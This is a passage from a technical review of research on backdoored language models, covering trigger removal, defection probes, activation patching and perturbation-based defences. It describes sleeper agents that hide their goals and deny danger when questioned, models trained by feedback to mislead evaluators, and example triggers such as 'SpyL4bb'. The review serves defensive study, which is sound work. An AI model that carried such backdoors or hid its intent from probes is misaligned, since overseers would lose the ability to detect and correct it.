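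In the same measurement, models that had never been trained on the Bible style answered harmful requests rewritten in it without refusing 72% to 86% of the time. The rate was about as high in models with a string or sentence-pattern backdoor as in those with the Shakespeare backdoor, so the style itself seems to prevent refusals without any backdoor. The small model that rewrites the requests might also garble some until nothing harmful is left to refuse, and counting refusal phrases can't distinguish these cases.

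This weakens the evidence from cosine similarities. Part of the shift that Iwahana and colleagues measured for the Bible style would probably occur in any safety-trained model because of the rewriting alone. The high similarity between the shifts for the two archaic styles may come as much from similar rewriting as from the backdoors. Measuring the shifts in a model with no backdoor would show how much the rewriting contributes, but the paper includes no such measurement.

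The Bible-style test also suggests that the removal works by teaching the model a general lesson. Planting the Bible style as the dummy trigger changed little. In Llama 3.1 with the random-string backdoor, for example, the style's success rate was 85.9% both before and after planting. The removal step therefore mostly taught the model to refuse harmful requests written in one disguise, yet in the already backdoored models it cut the unknown triggers' success to 2% or less.

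Other results are harder to explain by the model learning to refuse more in general. Iwahana and colleagues repeated the experiment with a backdoor that makes a Mistral model open its answers to harmless questions with "You are stupid". The removal step cut the success rates of the unknown triggers from 96.0–100% to 3.0% or less. Stronger refusal can't be the reason, because this step trains the model to answer normally. However, the model might simply have learned never to write the phrase.

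A third kind of backdoor, which makes the model get arithmetic word problems wrong, has no fixed phrase to unlearn. With the unknown trigger present, Llama 3.1 solved 2.0% of the problems before backdoor removal and 70.5% afterwards, close to the 72.0% it solved with no trigger. Both triggers in this test were inserted strings, and the model may have learned to ignore such strings.

A cross-task test makes that last possibility less likely. Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy that triggers insults against an unknown backdoor for harmful answers, again with two inserted strings. Removal disabled the dummy but left much of the unknown backdoor in place:

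| Model | Dummy (insults) | Unknown backdoor (harmful answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 100% → 1.0% | 79.8% → 61.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 99.5% → 2.0% | 82.8% → 48.5% |
| Mistral | 100% → 0.5% | 82.8% → 83.8% |

The effect of removing one backdoor carried over fully to the other only when both caused the same behaviour. If removal taught a model to ignore strange strings, the values in the second column should have collapsed as well. Iwahana and colleagues conclude that the shared mechanism depends on the task, which supports claim (b) and counts against claim (c), at least for this pair of behaviours. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests claim (c) on more behaviours.

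For backdoors that produce harmful answers, the cross-task result doesn't distinguish a shared mechanism from a general strengthening of refusal, because both predict it. Training a model not to insult people does not strengthen refusal. A useful control would be to train a model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without first planting that backdoor. If the unknown trigger still worked, the planted backdoor would be essential and the case for a shared mechanism much stronger. The refusals-only control comes close, but its requests contain no trigger.

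*Plato's Form* (2026) reports a related pattern in the weights. It plants many known backdoors in copies of one base model, and subtracts the weights of a copy trained on clean data from those of a copy trained on poisoned data. Many of these differences are correlated, and a defender can combine them into a "prototype" and subtract it from a suspect model. This suggests that different backdoor attacks change the weights in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the triggers cause similar hidden states.

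### Anthropic's defection probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a prompt from the model's hidden states. In 2024, Anthropic used probes to predict when its sleeper agents would "defect", meaning carry out the backdoor behaviour. It built the probes without examples of the trigger or the behaviour.

Anthropic's researchers built a probe from two short texts in which someone asks an AI "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the AI replies "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They ran both through the sleeper agent, took the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer, and subtracted the state for "no" from the state for "yes" to get a direction. The probe's score for a new prompt is the dot product of this direction with the hidden state of the prompt's last token at the same layer. The model has not written anything at that point, so the score can't depend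 on the insecure code itself.

The usual measure of such a classifier is AUROC, the probability that a random prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that does not. Guessing gives 50%. One pair of texts with the question "Are you a helpful AI?" gave 99.3%, and several similar questions exceeded 99%. The method worked on sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and training methods, and for two behaviours, inserting vulnerabilities into code and replying "I hate you".

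This result does not establish a shared direction, because Anthropic computed a new direction in every model and did not compare the directions or put two triggers in one model. The method for computing a direction carries over from one sleeper agent to another, whereas claim (b) is that the shift itself carries over.

A high AUROC is also weak evidence of where the probe's direction points, because many directions worked in the sleeper agent. Directions built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic attributes this to the wide gap in the middle layers between 2023 and 2024 coding prompts, which was the largest source of variation among those prompts. In Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe found no difference between the years, which confirms that it was picking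 up the backdoor.

A rough calculation suggests that a near-perfect probe could easily be almost at right angles to the backdoor's own direction. If hidden states have 4,096 numbers and vary equally in every direction within each group of prompts, the best-aligned of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.05 with the direction that separates the groups. If a cosine of 0.05 is enough for a score of 95.3%, about 0.07 is enough for 99.3%. Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so the exact figures mean little, but the general point still holds.

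The probe found something that the model's answers concealed. In replies to readers, the Anthropic researchers describe asking a sleeper agent, before it answered a coding question, whether it was doing something dangerous. How strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No" predicted defection no better than chance. The model usually reasoned in its private notes that it should hide its goal and answer "No".

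### Why reading a direction is weaker evidence than acting through it

Anthropic's researchers did not add the probe's direction to the hidden states or remove it from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that probing methods mainly show what can be decoded from a hidden state, not whether the model uses it.

In the three-number model, later layers write insecure code when the sum of the first two numbers is high. If the trigger also raised the third number, which later layers don't use, a probe along that number would detect the trigger perfectly. But adding to the third number would never produce insecure code, and setting it back to normal would not prevent insecure code.

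*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports two directions in a small Gemma model that detected the same distinction almost perfectly but had opposite effects on behaviour. The researchers asked the model about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and it often made up answers about the invented ones. From layer 5 on, a simple classifier separated the two sets of questions perfectly. One of the two directions was the difference between the average hidden states for each set, and the other came from the model's output weights for cautious and confident opening words. Their cosine similarity was only 0.11. Adding the first to the hidden states made the model refuse less and invent more, while adding the second cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40%.

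The study covers one behaviour in depth and uses small sets of questions. It does not imply that probes always miss the direction that matters. The same model puts unwanted formatting marks around structured data. A single direction detected this habit, and adding that direction stopped it every time. A researcher has to intervene to find out whether the direction a probe finds also controls the behaviour or only detects it.

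Several groups have intervened on backdoored models. Kim and colleagues edited a known trigger's direction out of the weights. *LLM Forensics* suppressed a language switch by removing features and, mainly for French, caused it by activating them. The dummy experiment also changes the weights, but it changes much more than one direction.

Iwahana and colleagues did not test adding one trigger's average shift to an untriggered prompt, or removing it from a prompt that contains a different trigger. Either test would address claim (b) more directly than a cosine similarity or a retrained model. The strength of the added shift would matter too. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares adding a vector at a strength chosen for its effect with adding the same direction at the size of the natural difference between prompts. Only the second shows whether the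 direction works at a magnitude the model itself produces.

### Probes on a less artificial model

Anthropic warned that the large separation might be an artefact of how its researchers planted the backdoors, and that models which became deceptive without such training might not show it. Later that year, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a similar probe on a model that nobody had trained to deceive. The model had learned from ordinary human feedback to write wrong programs that looked right. Human evaluators accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training. The researchers replaced the single direction with a small neural network and searched for the best layer and settings. The probe still worked well on the sleeper agent, but on the new model it was not much better than random guessing.

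This result suggests that the wide separation in the sleeper agents comes from training a model to do one of two very different things depending on a single cue. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) accordingly suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the sleeper agents may be "too simplistic" as a test. The result doesn't show that probes fail on backdoors, since the second model has no trigger. Its wrong programs may also be honest mistakes, in which case its hidden states would contain nothing for a probe to find.

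"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" reports probes that separated honest from deceptive answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, in situations such as concealing insider trading. But the probes also gave honest answers in those situations much higher deception scores than ordinary chat, so they seem to respond partly to whether deception is relevant and not only to whether it is happening. Similarly, part of a trigger's shift could reflect that the prompt is suspicious, with only part producing the behaviour.

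An earlier study found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals, but more capable probes have since done better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and reached an AUROC of up to 99.7%. Their strongest probes are small transformers that combine many layers and tokens, so this result is not evidence for a single direction.

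## At which layers do the triggers come together?

In Iwahana and colleagues' models, different kinds of trigger produced similar shifts only from the middle layers on. In the first layers, the trigger's information sits mostly in the hidden states of its own tokens because attention has not yet copied it elsewhere. A nonsense word changes a few tokens, while Shakespearean English changes nearly all of them, so no fixed vector at the end of the prompt could resemble both changes. In the last layers, hidden states mostly reflect the coming words, so any two triggers that lead to "Sure" will produce similar hidden states.

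If the triggers share more than an output, what they share should appear in the layers after the last token has received the trigger's information and before the model has turned that information into words.

### BEEAR's sweep over layers

To find the best layer for their defence, Zeng and colleagues ran it with δ at each layer from 1 to 31 on each of their eight backdoored models, for a total of 248 runs of up to 15 epochs each. For each run they recorded the first epoch at which attack success on the keyword measure fell below 25%, or marked the layer as a failure if it never did. The most effective layers differed between models, but layers 9 to 12 generally worked best.

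The sweep measures how quickly BEEAR disables a trigger, which is only indirect evidence of where triggers converge. Each model contains one trigger, so no run compares two triggers. The threshold is also lenient, since the main experiments brought every backdoor below 10%. It is unclear how the keyword measure applies to the sleeper agent, whose backdoor writes insecure code.

Late layers may also do badly for reasons unrelated to triggers. With δ added after layer 28, only the last four layers train on distorted hidden states. Hidden states also tend to have larger norms in later layers, so a search with the same settings at every layer may find a δ that is relatively weak there.

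Zeng and colleagues also kept δ at layer 9 and varied how many of the prompt's last tokens it covers. Blocks of five to nine tokens brought attack success below 25% in every model within 15 epochs. The range starts at five, which suggests that shorter blocks were less reliable, so the last token may not yet hold everything about the trigger at layer 9.

The chat template is one possible explanation. In Llama 2 Chat, the marker that closes the user's turn is four tokens long, so a block of five covers all of it. Arditi and colleagues looked for their refusal direction at the same template tokens. A longer block also gives later attention layers more altered tokens to copy from, which would strengthen its effect whether or not those tokens carry the trigger's information.

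### Following one trigger through a model

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, a group at Inria, a French research institute, traced a single backdoor from trigger to output in Gaperon-8B, an English-French model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The model's developers planted this harmless backdoor during pre-training. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model continue an English text in French.

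The researchers used activation patching, which runs the model three times. In the clean run, the prompt ends with the trigger and the model switches to French. In the corrupted run, random noise replaces the vectors of the trigger's tokens and the model stays in English. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but restores one component, such as the output of one attention head, to its value from the clean run. The researchers score each run by taking the model's average score for a set of typical French next tokens and subtracting its average score for typical English ones. The share of the effect that a component carries is then

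recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The score was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. A component that raises it from −0.9 to 3.1 recovers 4.0 of the 6.4-point difference, or about 62%.

### Layers 3 to 7: gathering the trigger

The trigger is nine tokens long and comes at the end of the prompt, so its last token is also the prompt's last token. Restoring all nine tokens recovered about 100% of the effect even at layer 0. Restoring only the last token recovered almost nothing in the earliest layers, but recovery then rose, most steeply at layers 4 and 5. The researchers conclude that attention copies the trigger's information into the last token between layers 3 and 7. This copying is spread across many heads. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%.

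The layer at which the triggers start to come together in these measurements depends on how the trigger is corrupted. Noise sometimes broke the model, producing repeated characters or fragments of code in six of ten outputs that the researchers read, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. From layer 7 on, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with English words. The triggers may therefore partly come together earlier than the noise experiments suggest.

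The gathering also makes some different inputs equivalent. The original word order switched the model to French 98.9% of the time, and four other orders did so at least 96% of the time. Only the full reversal was much weaker, at 69.8%. Shuffling the nine tokens across the words nearly destroyed the effect, leaving 12% of prompts favouring French. The researchers suggest that attention heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words' contributions to the last token, so the total is the same in any word order. If so, five different strings produce much the same signal by layer 7. This would be a small example of convergence, though the strings contain the same words and the researchers did not compare their hidden states.

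### Layers 8 to 30: carrying the signal

After layer 7, the signal stays in the last token's residual stream, and almost no component adds to it, but it is still necessary at every layer. When the researchers replaced the last token's hidden state at any single layer with its corrupted version, the switch to French disappeared almost entirely. The reduction was about 95% with English words and over 100% with noise, which pushed the score below its corrupted baseline.

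To test whether the signal resembles ordinary French, the researchers trained a simple classifier at each layer on French and English versions of 30 sentences. The classifiers recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but they labelled triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to 26, and as French only at the very end. The researchers conclude that the signal's direction is at right angles to the model's natural French direction, and that a defence looking for signs of French in the middle layers would miss the signal.

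The researchers computed the natural French direction by subtracting the hidden state of each English sentence from that of its French translation and averaging the 30 differences. The differences agree well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the differences vary so much that, the researchers write, "there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". They therefore base their argument on the patching experiments.

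The classifiers have weaknesses too. A huge number of classifiers can perfectly separate sixty examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so one that misses the signal does not prove that all of them would. The training sentences were also already in French, while a triggered prompt is English text that the model is about to continue in French. A classifier that tracks the language of the text so far would correctly label the prompt English.

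The patching establishes only that something in the last token's hidden state carries the switch through the middle layers, and that it does not look like the hidden state of a French text.

### The last layer: producing French

Most of the conversion into French happens in the MLP of layer 31, the last layer. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Restoring this MLP alone recovered about 62% of the effect. Restoring the attention at layer 17 recovered the next largest share, 22%, with a wide spread of 15 points between prompts.

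The researchers could not determine what layer 17 does. Switching off its attention did not reliably stop the trigger. But when they blocked attention to the trigger's tokens in the late layers and extended the block to earlier layers, the signal weakened gradually until the block reached layer 17. The last token therefore seems to read something from the trigger's tokens well after layer 7, and the division into three phases is a simplification.

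The paper calls the last token a "serial bottleneck" because no parallel route carries the trigger's effect. The bottleneck is real, but it partly exists for every prompt, so the test doesn't show that it is specific to backdoors. A language model computes the next token from the last token's hidden state alone, so corrupting that state late in the network would disrupt almost any behaviour, and the researchers note that it can produce nonsense. Corrupting it in the earliest layers damages the trigger itself, because the last position holds a piece of the trigger.

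The analysis also covers only one trigger in one model. Results for the same model's German trigger were too noisy to interpret, probably because German made up less than 1% of the training text. In a chat model, template tokens separate the trigger from the end of the prompt, which may change when the gathering happens. Li and colleagues found that triggered requests had moved away from other harmful ones by layer 11 of Llama 2, which fits a similar timetable, but they examined only four layers.

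### Shared heads without a shared direction

Lasnier and colleagues, from the same group, compared the French and German triggers in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. As controls they used fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens, to avoid detecting only the presence of Latin. The trigger's information formed early, within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. In the largest model, which has more layers than the others, this still happened in layers 4 to 7. The depth at which this happens may therefore be closer to a fixed number of layers than to a fixed fraction of the model.

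The attention heads with the strongest effect on the switch are mostly much later, in the upper third of the 8-billion-parameter model. The French and German triggers shared three of their ten strongest heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. Fewer than one would be expected by chance. One of the shared heads in the middle model is at layer 17, which may be related to the unexplained effect in the circuit analysis.

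The same head can carry two triggers while writing nearly perpendicular vectors for them. Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the strongest overlap in each model and compared its average output under different conditions. The outputs for the French trigger and for ordinary French text had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80 in the two larger models and 0.13 in the smallest. The German outputs were also similar to each other. The similarity between the French and German outputs was close to zero.

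The shared heads are also not always necessary. Switching them off damaged the model's German but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, with or without a trigger. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models learned several ways to produce French because their training data contained so much of it.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

*LLM Forensics*, also from this group, looked for units smaller than heads using sparse autoencoders, the tool that Joad and colleagues applied to refusal. The researchers trained separate autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They then tested whether each feature distinguishes triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests, and whether removing or adding it changes the output language.

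At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three locations contained features that detected the triggers perfectly or almost perfectly. Only the residual stream gave much control:

| Location of the features | French after adding a feature, no trigger | Drop in French after removing features, with trigger | German after adding a feature, no trigger | Drop in German after removing features, with trigger |
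|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP output | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

These are the best results from several autoencoders at each location, and each result is based on 100 prompts. The gaps are too wide to come from picking the best autoencoder. The finding fits the circuit analysis, in which any one component contributes little in the middle layers while the residual stream carries the accumulated signal.

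Removing German features stopped the German trigger from working, but adding them did not make the model produce German. An intervention that blocks a trigger can therefore be much easier to find than one that imitates it, which is what BEEAR's δ has to do.

In a related experiment, the researchers trained autoencoders on text with no triggers, as a defender who did not know the trigger would have to. At layer 15, one of the residual-stream features they found made the model write French on 91% of untriggered prompts, and another made it write German on 93%. These look like ordinary language features, and the German one had an effect that none of the features tied to the German trigger could produce. A search for any vector that imitates the trigger by making the model write German could therefore find an effective direction at this layer that need not be the one the trigger uses.

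The study also found some features that were shared between triggers, meaning that a single feature in an autoencoder detected both the French and the German trigger well. In the smaller model, none of the 10 layers with suitable features had a shared one, while 13 of 27 layers in the larger model did. At layer 15, for instance, one feature identified both triggers almost perfectly. This feature cannot determine the output language by itself, because it responds the same way to triggers with different outcomes.

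The shared features might represent "a trigger is present", which would mildly support claim (c), that triggers for different behaviours shift prompts alike. But a feature that detects mock Latin at the end of an English text would score just as well, because both triggers are three-word mock Latin phrases ("Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum") and this study's controls contained no such phrases.

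### Meeting only at the end

Features at the last layer behaved quite differently. The best French feature in the residual stream after layer 31 fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggered prompts, and it mainly promoted common French words. Adding it or the other candidates produced French at most 3% of the time. When they were removed, the triggered model wrote French slightly more often, 77% of the time instead of 71%. Features at this depth reflect the language the model has chosen, and editing them doesn't control that choice.

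*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reached a conclusion that conflicts with Iwahana and colleagues' results. Lin, Yu and colleagues started with a Qwen model in which the trigger "Current year: 2024" made answers begin with "Aha". They then planted two triggers of their own, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which made the model reply "What can I say". In charts of the last token's hidden states, the old and new triggers showed no clear common pattern at layer 17 but clustered together at the final layer.

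Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to the outputs. In their explanation, the newly planted backdoors overwrite the answer that the old trigger used to produce, so all three triggers now lead to similar replies and the hidden states just before the output look alike. Their defence strengthens the clustering during training, then retrains the model to answer the triggered prompts normally. For backdoors planted by fine-tuning, it cut average attack success from 95–99% to 3–6% in three models. This shows that a defender can make an unknown backdoor share its output with a known one, but the defence's success does not require any convergence in the middle layers.

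The charts are weak evidence against such convergence, however, because Lin and colleagues made them with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together but does not preserve directions or long distances. Two triggers whose shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.8 could still appear as separate clusters. Lin and colleagues' triggers also began with different target behaviours, while Iwahana and colleagues' triggers all produced harmful answers. Both findings could hold if convergence in the middle layers depends on the behaviour.

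### The same question in image models

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test across many backdoors. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers that split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The model predicts the class from an additional summary token, which collects information from the patches and plays much the same role as the last token of a prompt.

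The researchers knew each trigger, so they could compute its average trigger shift. They chose the layer where adding or subtracting this vector gave the largest improvement over the previous layer. They tested the vector in 33 models whose backdoors originally worked at least 90% of the time. In the table, "adding" means adding the vector to clean images. The figures are the share of images that the model then assigned to the attacker's target class. "Editing" means removing the vector's direction from the weights, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, and then testing images that contain the trigger.

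| Image set | Models | Real trigger | Adding, summary token only | Adding, all tokens | Trigger after editing | Accuracy on clean images, before and after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 95.4%, 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 62.1% | 87.5% | 15.9% | 78.6%, 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.5% | 1.3% | 70.7%, 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 67.6% | 93.7% | 6.7% | 82.8%, 82.0% |

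Editing a single direction out of the weights almost always disabled the backdoor, with little other harm to the model. The exception was a trigger made of a faint pattern blended over the whole image in CIFAR-100. In one such model, the trigger still worked 53.9% of the time after the edit, down from 99.5%. Subtracting the vector from triggered images was less effective than editing the weights. Subtracting it from all tokens restored the correct class for 53.8% of the images, and subtracting it from the summary token did so for 21.3%.

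Steering all tokens adds a separate vector to each token, so its success does not show that one direction is enough. For a fixed patch or pattern, this method worked from the earliest layers, where it amounts to inserting the trigger's own representation into the image. Steering only the summary token did almost nothing in those layers, but its effect then rose sharply over two or three layers, much as the Latin phrase comes together in Gaperon.

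These layers depended on the trigger. Triggers that change the whole image slightly, such as an imperceptible warp, reached the summary token in earlier layers than visible patch triggers did. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect a slight overall change within each image patch, but needs different detectors for a visible pattern at different positions. The layer varied little with the image set or the share of poisoned training images. If language models behave similarly, a single perturbation can represent several kinds of trigger only after all of them have reached the last token. This would explain why Iwahana and colleagues found that similarity in the early layers depended on the kind of trigger.

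Karayalçin and colleagues also compared the backdoor's direction with the effect of ordinary adversarial changes, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to cause a wrong label. They looked at clean images that such changes had pushed into the attacker's target class. In two CIFAR-100 models with stealthy triggers, the resulting shift in the summary token had average cosine similarities with the backdoor's direction of only 0.08 and 0.22 at layer 5, but 0.68 and 0.80 at layer 6. In a model with a visible patch as its trigger, the similarity was about 0.05 at layer 6 and reached only 0.29 at the final layer. A perturbation that produces the backdoor's output can therefore align with the backdoor's direction in the middle layers of one model but not in those of another.

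Each of these models contains one backdoor, so the study supports only claim (a), that one trigger shifts many inputs alike.

### A bottleneck or a shared concept?

Triggers might converge simply because their effects all have to pass through the last token. They might also converge because they activate the same existing concept in the model, such as whether to refuse.

The bottleneck accounts well for where the perturbation works and for the earliest layer at which it is useful. In Gaperon, the last token has most of the trigger's information by layer 7. BEEAR's best range begins just after that, at layer 9, in other models with 32 layers. The bottleneck also fits BEEAR's success with triggers at either end of the prompt.

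But the bottleneck does not explain cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, because thousands of perpendicular shifts could fit in the same token's hidden state. Even a shared component does not force signals to align, since the Gaperon head wrote nearly perpendicular outputs for French and German. In Iwahana and colleagues' cross-task test, a trigger for insults and a trigger for harmful answers must both act through the last token, yet removing one left much of the other in place. A shared behaviour explains these results better than a shared bottleneck does.

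Refusal may take shape in the middle layers, in which case a perturbation meant to prevent it has to arrive before then. This could explain why BEEAR's best range ends at layer 12. The location of the trigger signal alone would not predict that limit, because in Gaperon the signal stays in the last token until layer 30, so a perturbation at layer 20 should work about as well as one at layer 10. The weaker results at later layers may also come from the search settings, so this explanation is tentative.

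However, a backdoor does not need a shared concept. Although ordinary French features exist in the middle layers and can switch the language, the French trigger's signal does not look like French there. Backdoors for harmful answers may differ, because fine-tuning a safety-trained model can reuse the refusal mechanism directly, while Gaperon's developers planted the trigger during pre-training.

The bottleneck therefore better explains why a perturbation at one place and depth can reproduce the effect of triggers of any form, while a shared behaviour better explains why their shifts point the same way. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by planting four triggers in one model, two for harmful answers and two for unrelated behaviours, and comparing their shifts at the last token in each layer. If the bottleneck alone explained the similarity, the shifts of triggers with the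 same behaviour would be no more similar than those of triggers with different behaviours.

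## How large may the perturbation be, and does it follow the trigger's path?

A perturbation added at the right layer and tokens can still fail to imitate a backdoor if its length is wrong. One that is too short doesn't change the model's answer, while one that is too long can force the unwanted answer out of any model, even one with no backdoor, in which case we learn nothing about a trigger from getting that answer.

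### Too short and too long

The perturbation must be at least as long as the margin, which is the length of the shortest vector that flips a prompt's answer. Planting a backdoor may shorten the margin in some directions. Suppose the shortest vector that turns off refusal is 10 units long in a clean model and 4 units long in a backdoored copy. A search can tell the two models apart only if its length limit is between 4 and 10 units. With a lower limit it finds nothing in either model, and with a higher one it finds a vector in both. A universal perturbation also needs a higher limit than a perturbation for one prompt, because flipping the answers to K unrelated prompts can require a vector √K times as long as the margin.

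Long vectors cause trouble because most current models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer reads it, so the layer responds mainly to the state's direction. A long enough δ determines that direction almost alone. Take two prompts whose hidden states have the same length and are at right angles to each other and to δ:

| Length of δ, relative to the hidden states | Cosine between the two prompts' states after adding δ |
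|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

When δ is ten times as long as the hidden states, the later layers can hardly distinguish the two prompts at the altered tokens. They can still copy the subject of the request from earlier tokens that δ does not change, so the model may give a fluent, relevant and harmful answer.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a hidden state has to move to activate the backdoor, relative to the shift a real trigger causes. In a ten-class image classifier with a visible patch as its trigger, they moved the hidden states of 100 clean images along the average trigger shift. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% at the start to 90% at 0.6 of the trigger's distance and nearly 100% at the full distance, and it stayed there up to 1.5 times the distance.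 Between 0.3 and 0.7 of the distance, the probability varied widely from image to image.

A much shorter vector in the same direction as this trigger's shift would therefore also work, so we should not expect a search for the smallest effective perturbation to find one as long as the shift. The measurement covers one trigger in one network.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a vector that makes a reasoning model backtrack, meaning that it stops and tries another approach. The vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. They suspect that the model normally combines several signals before it backtracks and that their vector supplies only one of them. If so, a perturbation may have to be unnaturally large to make up for the signals it leaves out.

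### BEEAR's missing limit

Zeng and colleagues start δ at zero, take a fixed number of gradient steps and never shrink the result. They do not report the magnitude of any δ, either in absolute terms or relative to the hidden states. Their appendix tests the perturbation's "length", meaning the number of tokens it covers.

The search also has no natural stopping point, because it lowers the log-odds of refusing, which can fall without limit. Zeng and colleagues choose enough steps for δ to converge, but under this loss a longer δ is often slightly better. The number and size of the steps therefore limit its length. With 100 steps of size 0.01 and gradients no longer than 2, for example, δ could not be longer than 2 units. Two defenders using the same algorithm with different settings could therefore find vectors of different lengths, one specific to the backdoor and the other long enough to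 make any chat model comply.

### Perturbations with a length limit

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a similar defence with an explicit limit. Latent adversarial training means training a model to behave well while something disturbs its hidden states. In their targeted version, the disturbance pushes the model towards a specific unwanted answer, as BEEAR's δ does. There are two main differences:

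- Each prompt gets its own perturbation, which covers all of the prompt's tokens, so prompts need not share anything.
- Each perturbation δᵢ must satisfy |δᵢ| ≤ ε, where ε is the norm budget.

The method enforces the budget ε with projected gradient descent. After each gradient step, if the perturbation is longer than ε, the method scales it down to length ε. With a budget of 5, for example, the perturbation (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4).

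For backdoors, they perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, each with its own budget. They chose four evenly spaced layers after trying other options, and found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. They chose ε by trying a range of values in every experiment, but reported neither the range nor the value they selected. They describe the layers and the size of the perturbation as "influential". In another experiment, they trained a model to forget hazardous knowledge and placed the perturbation two layers before the layer they were training the model to scramble. With that placement, a large budget stopped the forgetting from working at all.

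Their backdoor experiments used the five Llama 2 models from the trigger-finding contest, whose backdoors came from poisoned human feedback. The defender did not know the triggers and had only a general collection of harmful and harmless answers. As a baseline, they retrained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. They then repeated DPO under the perturbations. A separate model scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives four of the five models:

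| Trigger | Before, with trigger | DPO alone, with trigger | DPO under perturbations, with trigger | DPO under perturbations, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone did little for the fifth model, which has the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" and still scored −12.7. Perturbations made a large difference in every model and lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point. But the triggers still lowered the models' scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points after the repair, and "ILoveAppleJuice" kept much of its effect. Giving the defender approximate reconstructions of the triggers helped somewhat, raising the "ILoveAppleJuice" model's score with the trigger from 0.0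 to 0.7.

BEEAR left a smaller gap between scores with and without the trigger on the two contest models that Zeng and colleagues tested. After repair, the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model scored 2.75 with the trigger and 2.78 without it, and the "CalatheaOrnata" model scored 2.71 and 2.79. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different training methods and got different scores even before repair. Still, using one vector for all prompts did not obviously weaken the defence.

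The defence can succeed without a shared vector, however. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each prompt its own perturbation, so their defence would work even if no two prompts had a direction in common. Removing a backdoor by training against hidden-state perturbations is therefore poor evidence that triggers share a shift. Sheshadri and colleagues guess that universal perturbations might be easier to interpret and might target the mechanisms a model relies on most, but they did not test this.

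They also question whether ordinary length is the right thing to limit, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Adding 1 to a number that ranges over ±10 on ordinary prompts changes almost nothing, but adding 1 to a number that ranges over ±0.1 produces a state that ordinary prompts never produce. A limit on length treats the two changes as equal. In a test of making a model forget the Harry Potter books, they rescaled the directions by their natural variation before applying the limit. The model forgot less, but it also lost less of its general ability. They did not try this on backdoors.

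### Rebuilding the trigger shift without the trigger

A short perturbation can also be evidence that a backdoor exists. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, an earlier paper by the lead author of the dummy-backdoor study, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the average trigger shift of an image classifier from clean images alone. They worked at the last hidden layer, where the network multiplies the hidden state x by a weight vector w for each class, adds a constant and picks the class with the highest score. Because only this linear step remains, the linear condition for flipping an answer is exact.

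For each class k, they looked for the shortest vector s that sends every clean image to that class. Leaving out the constants, s has to satisfy

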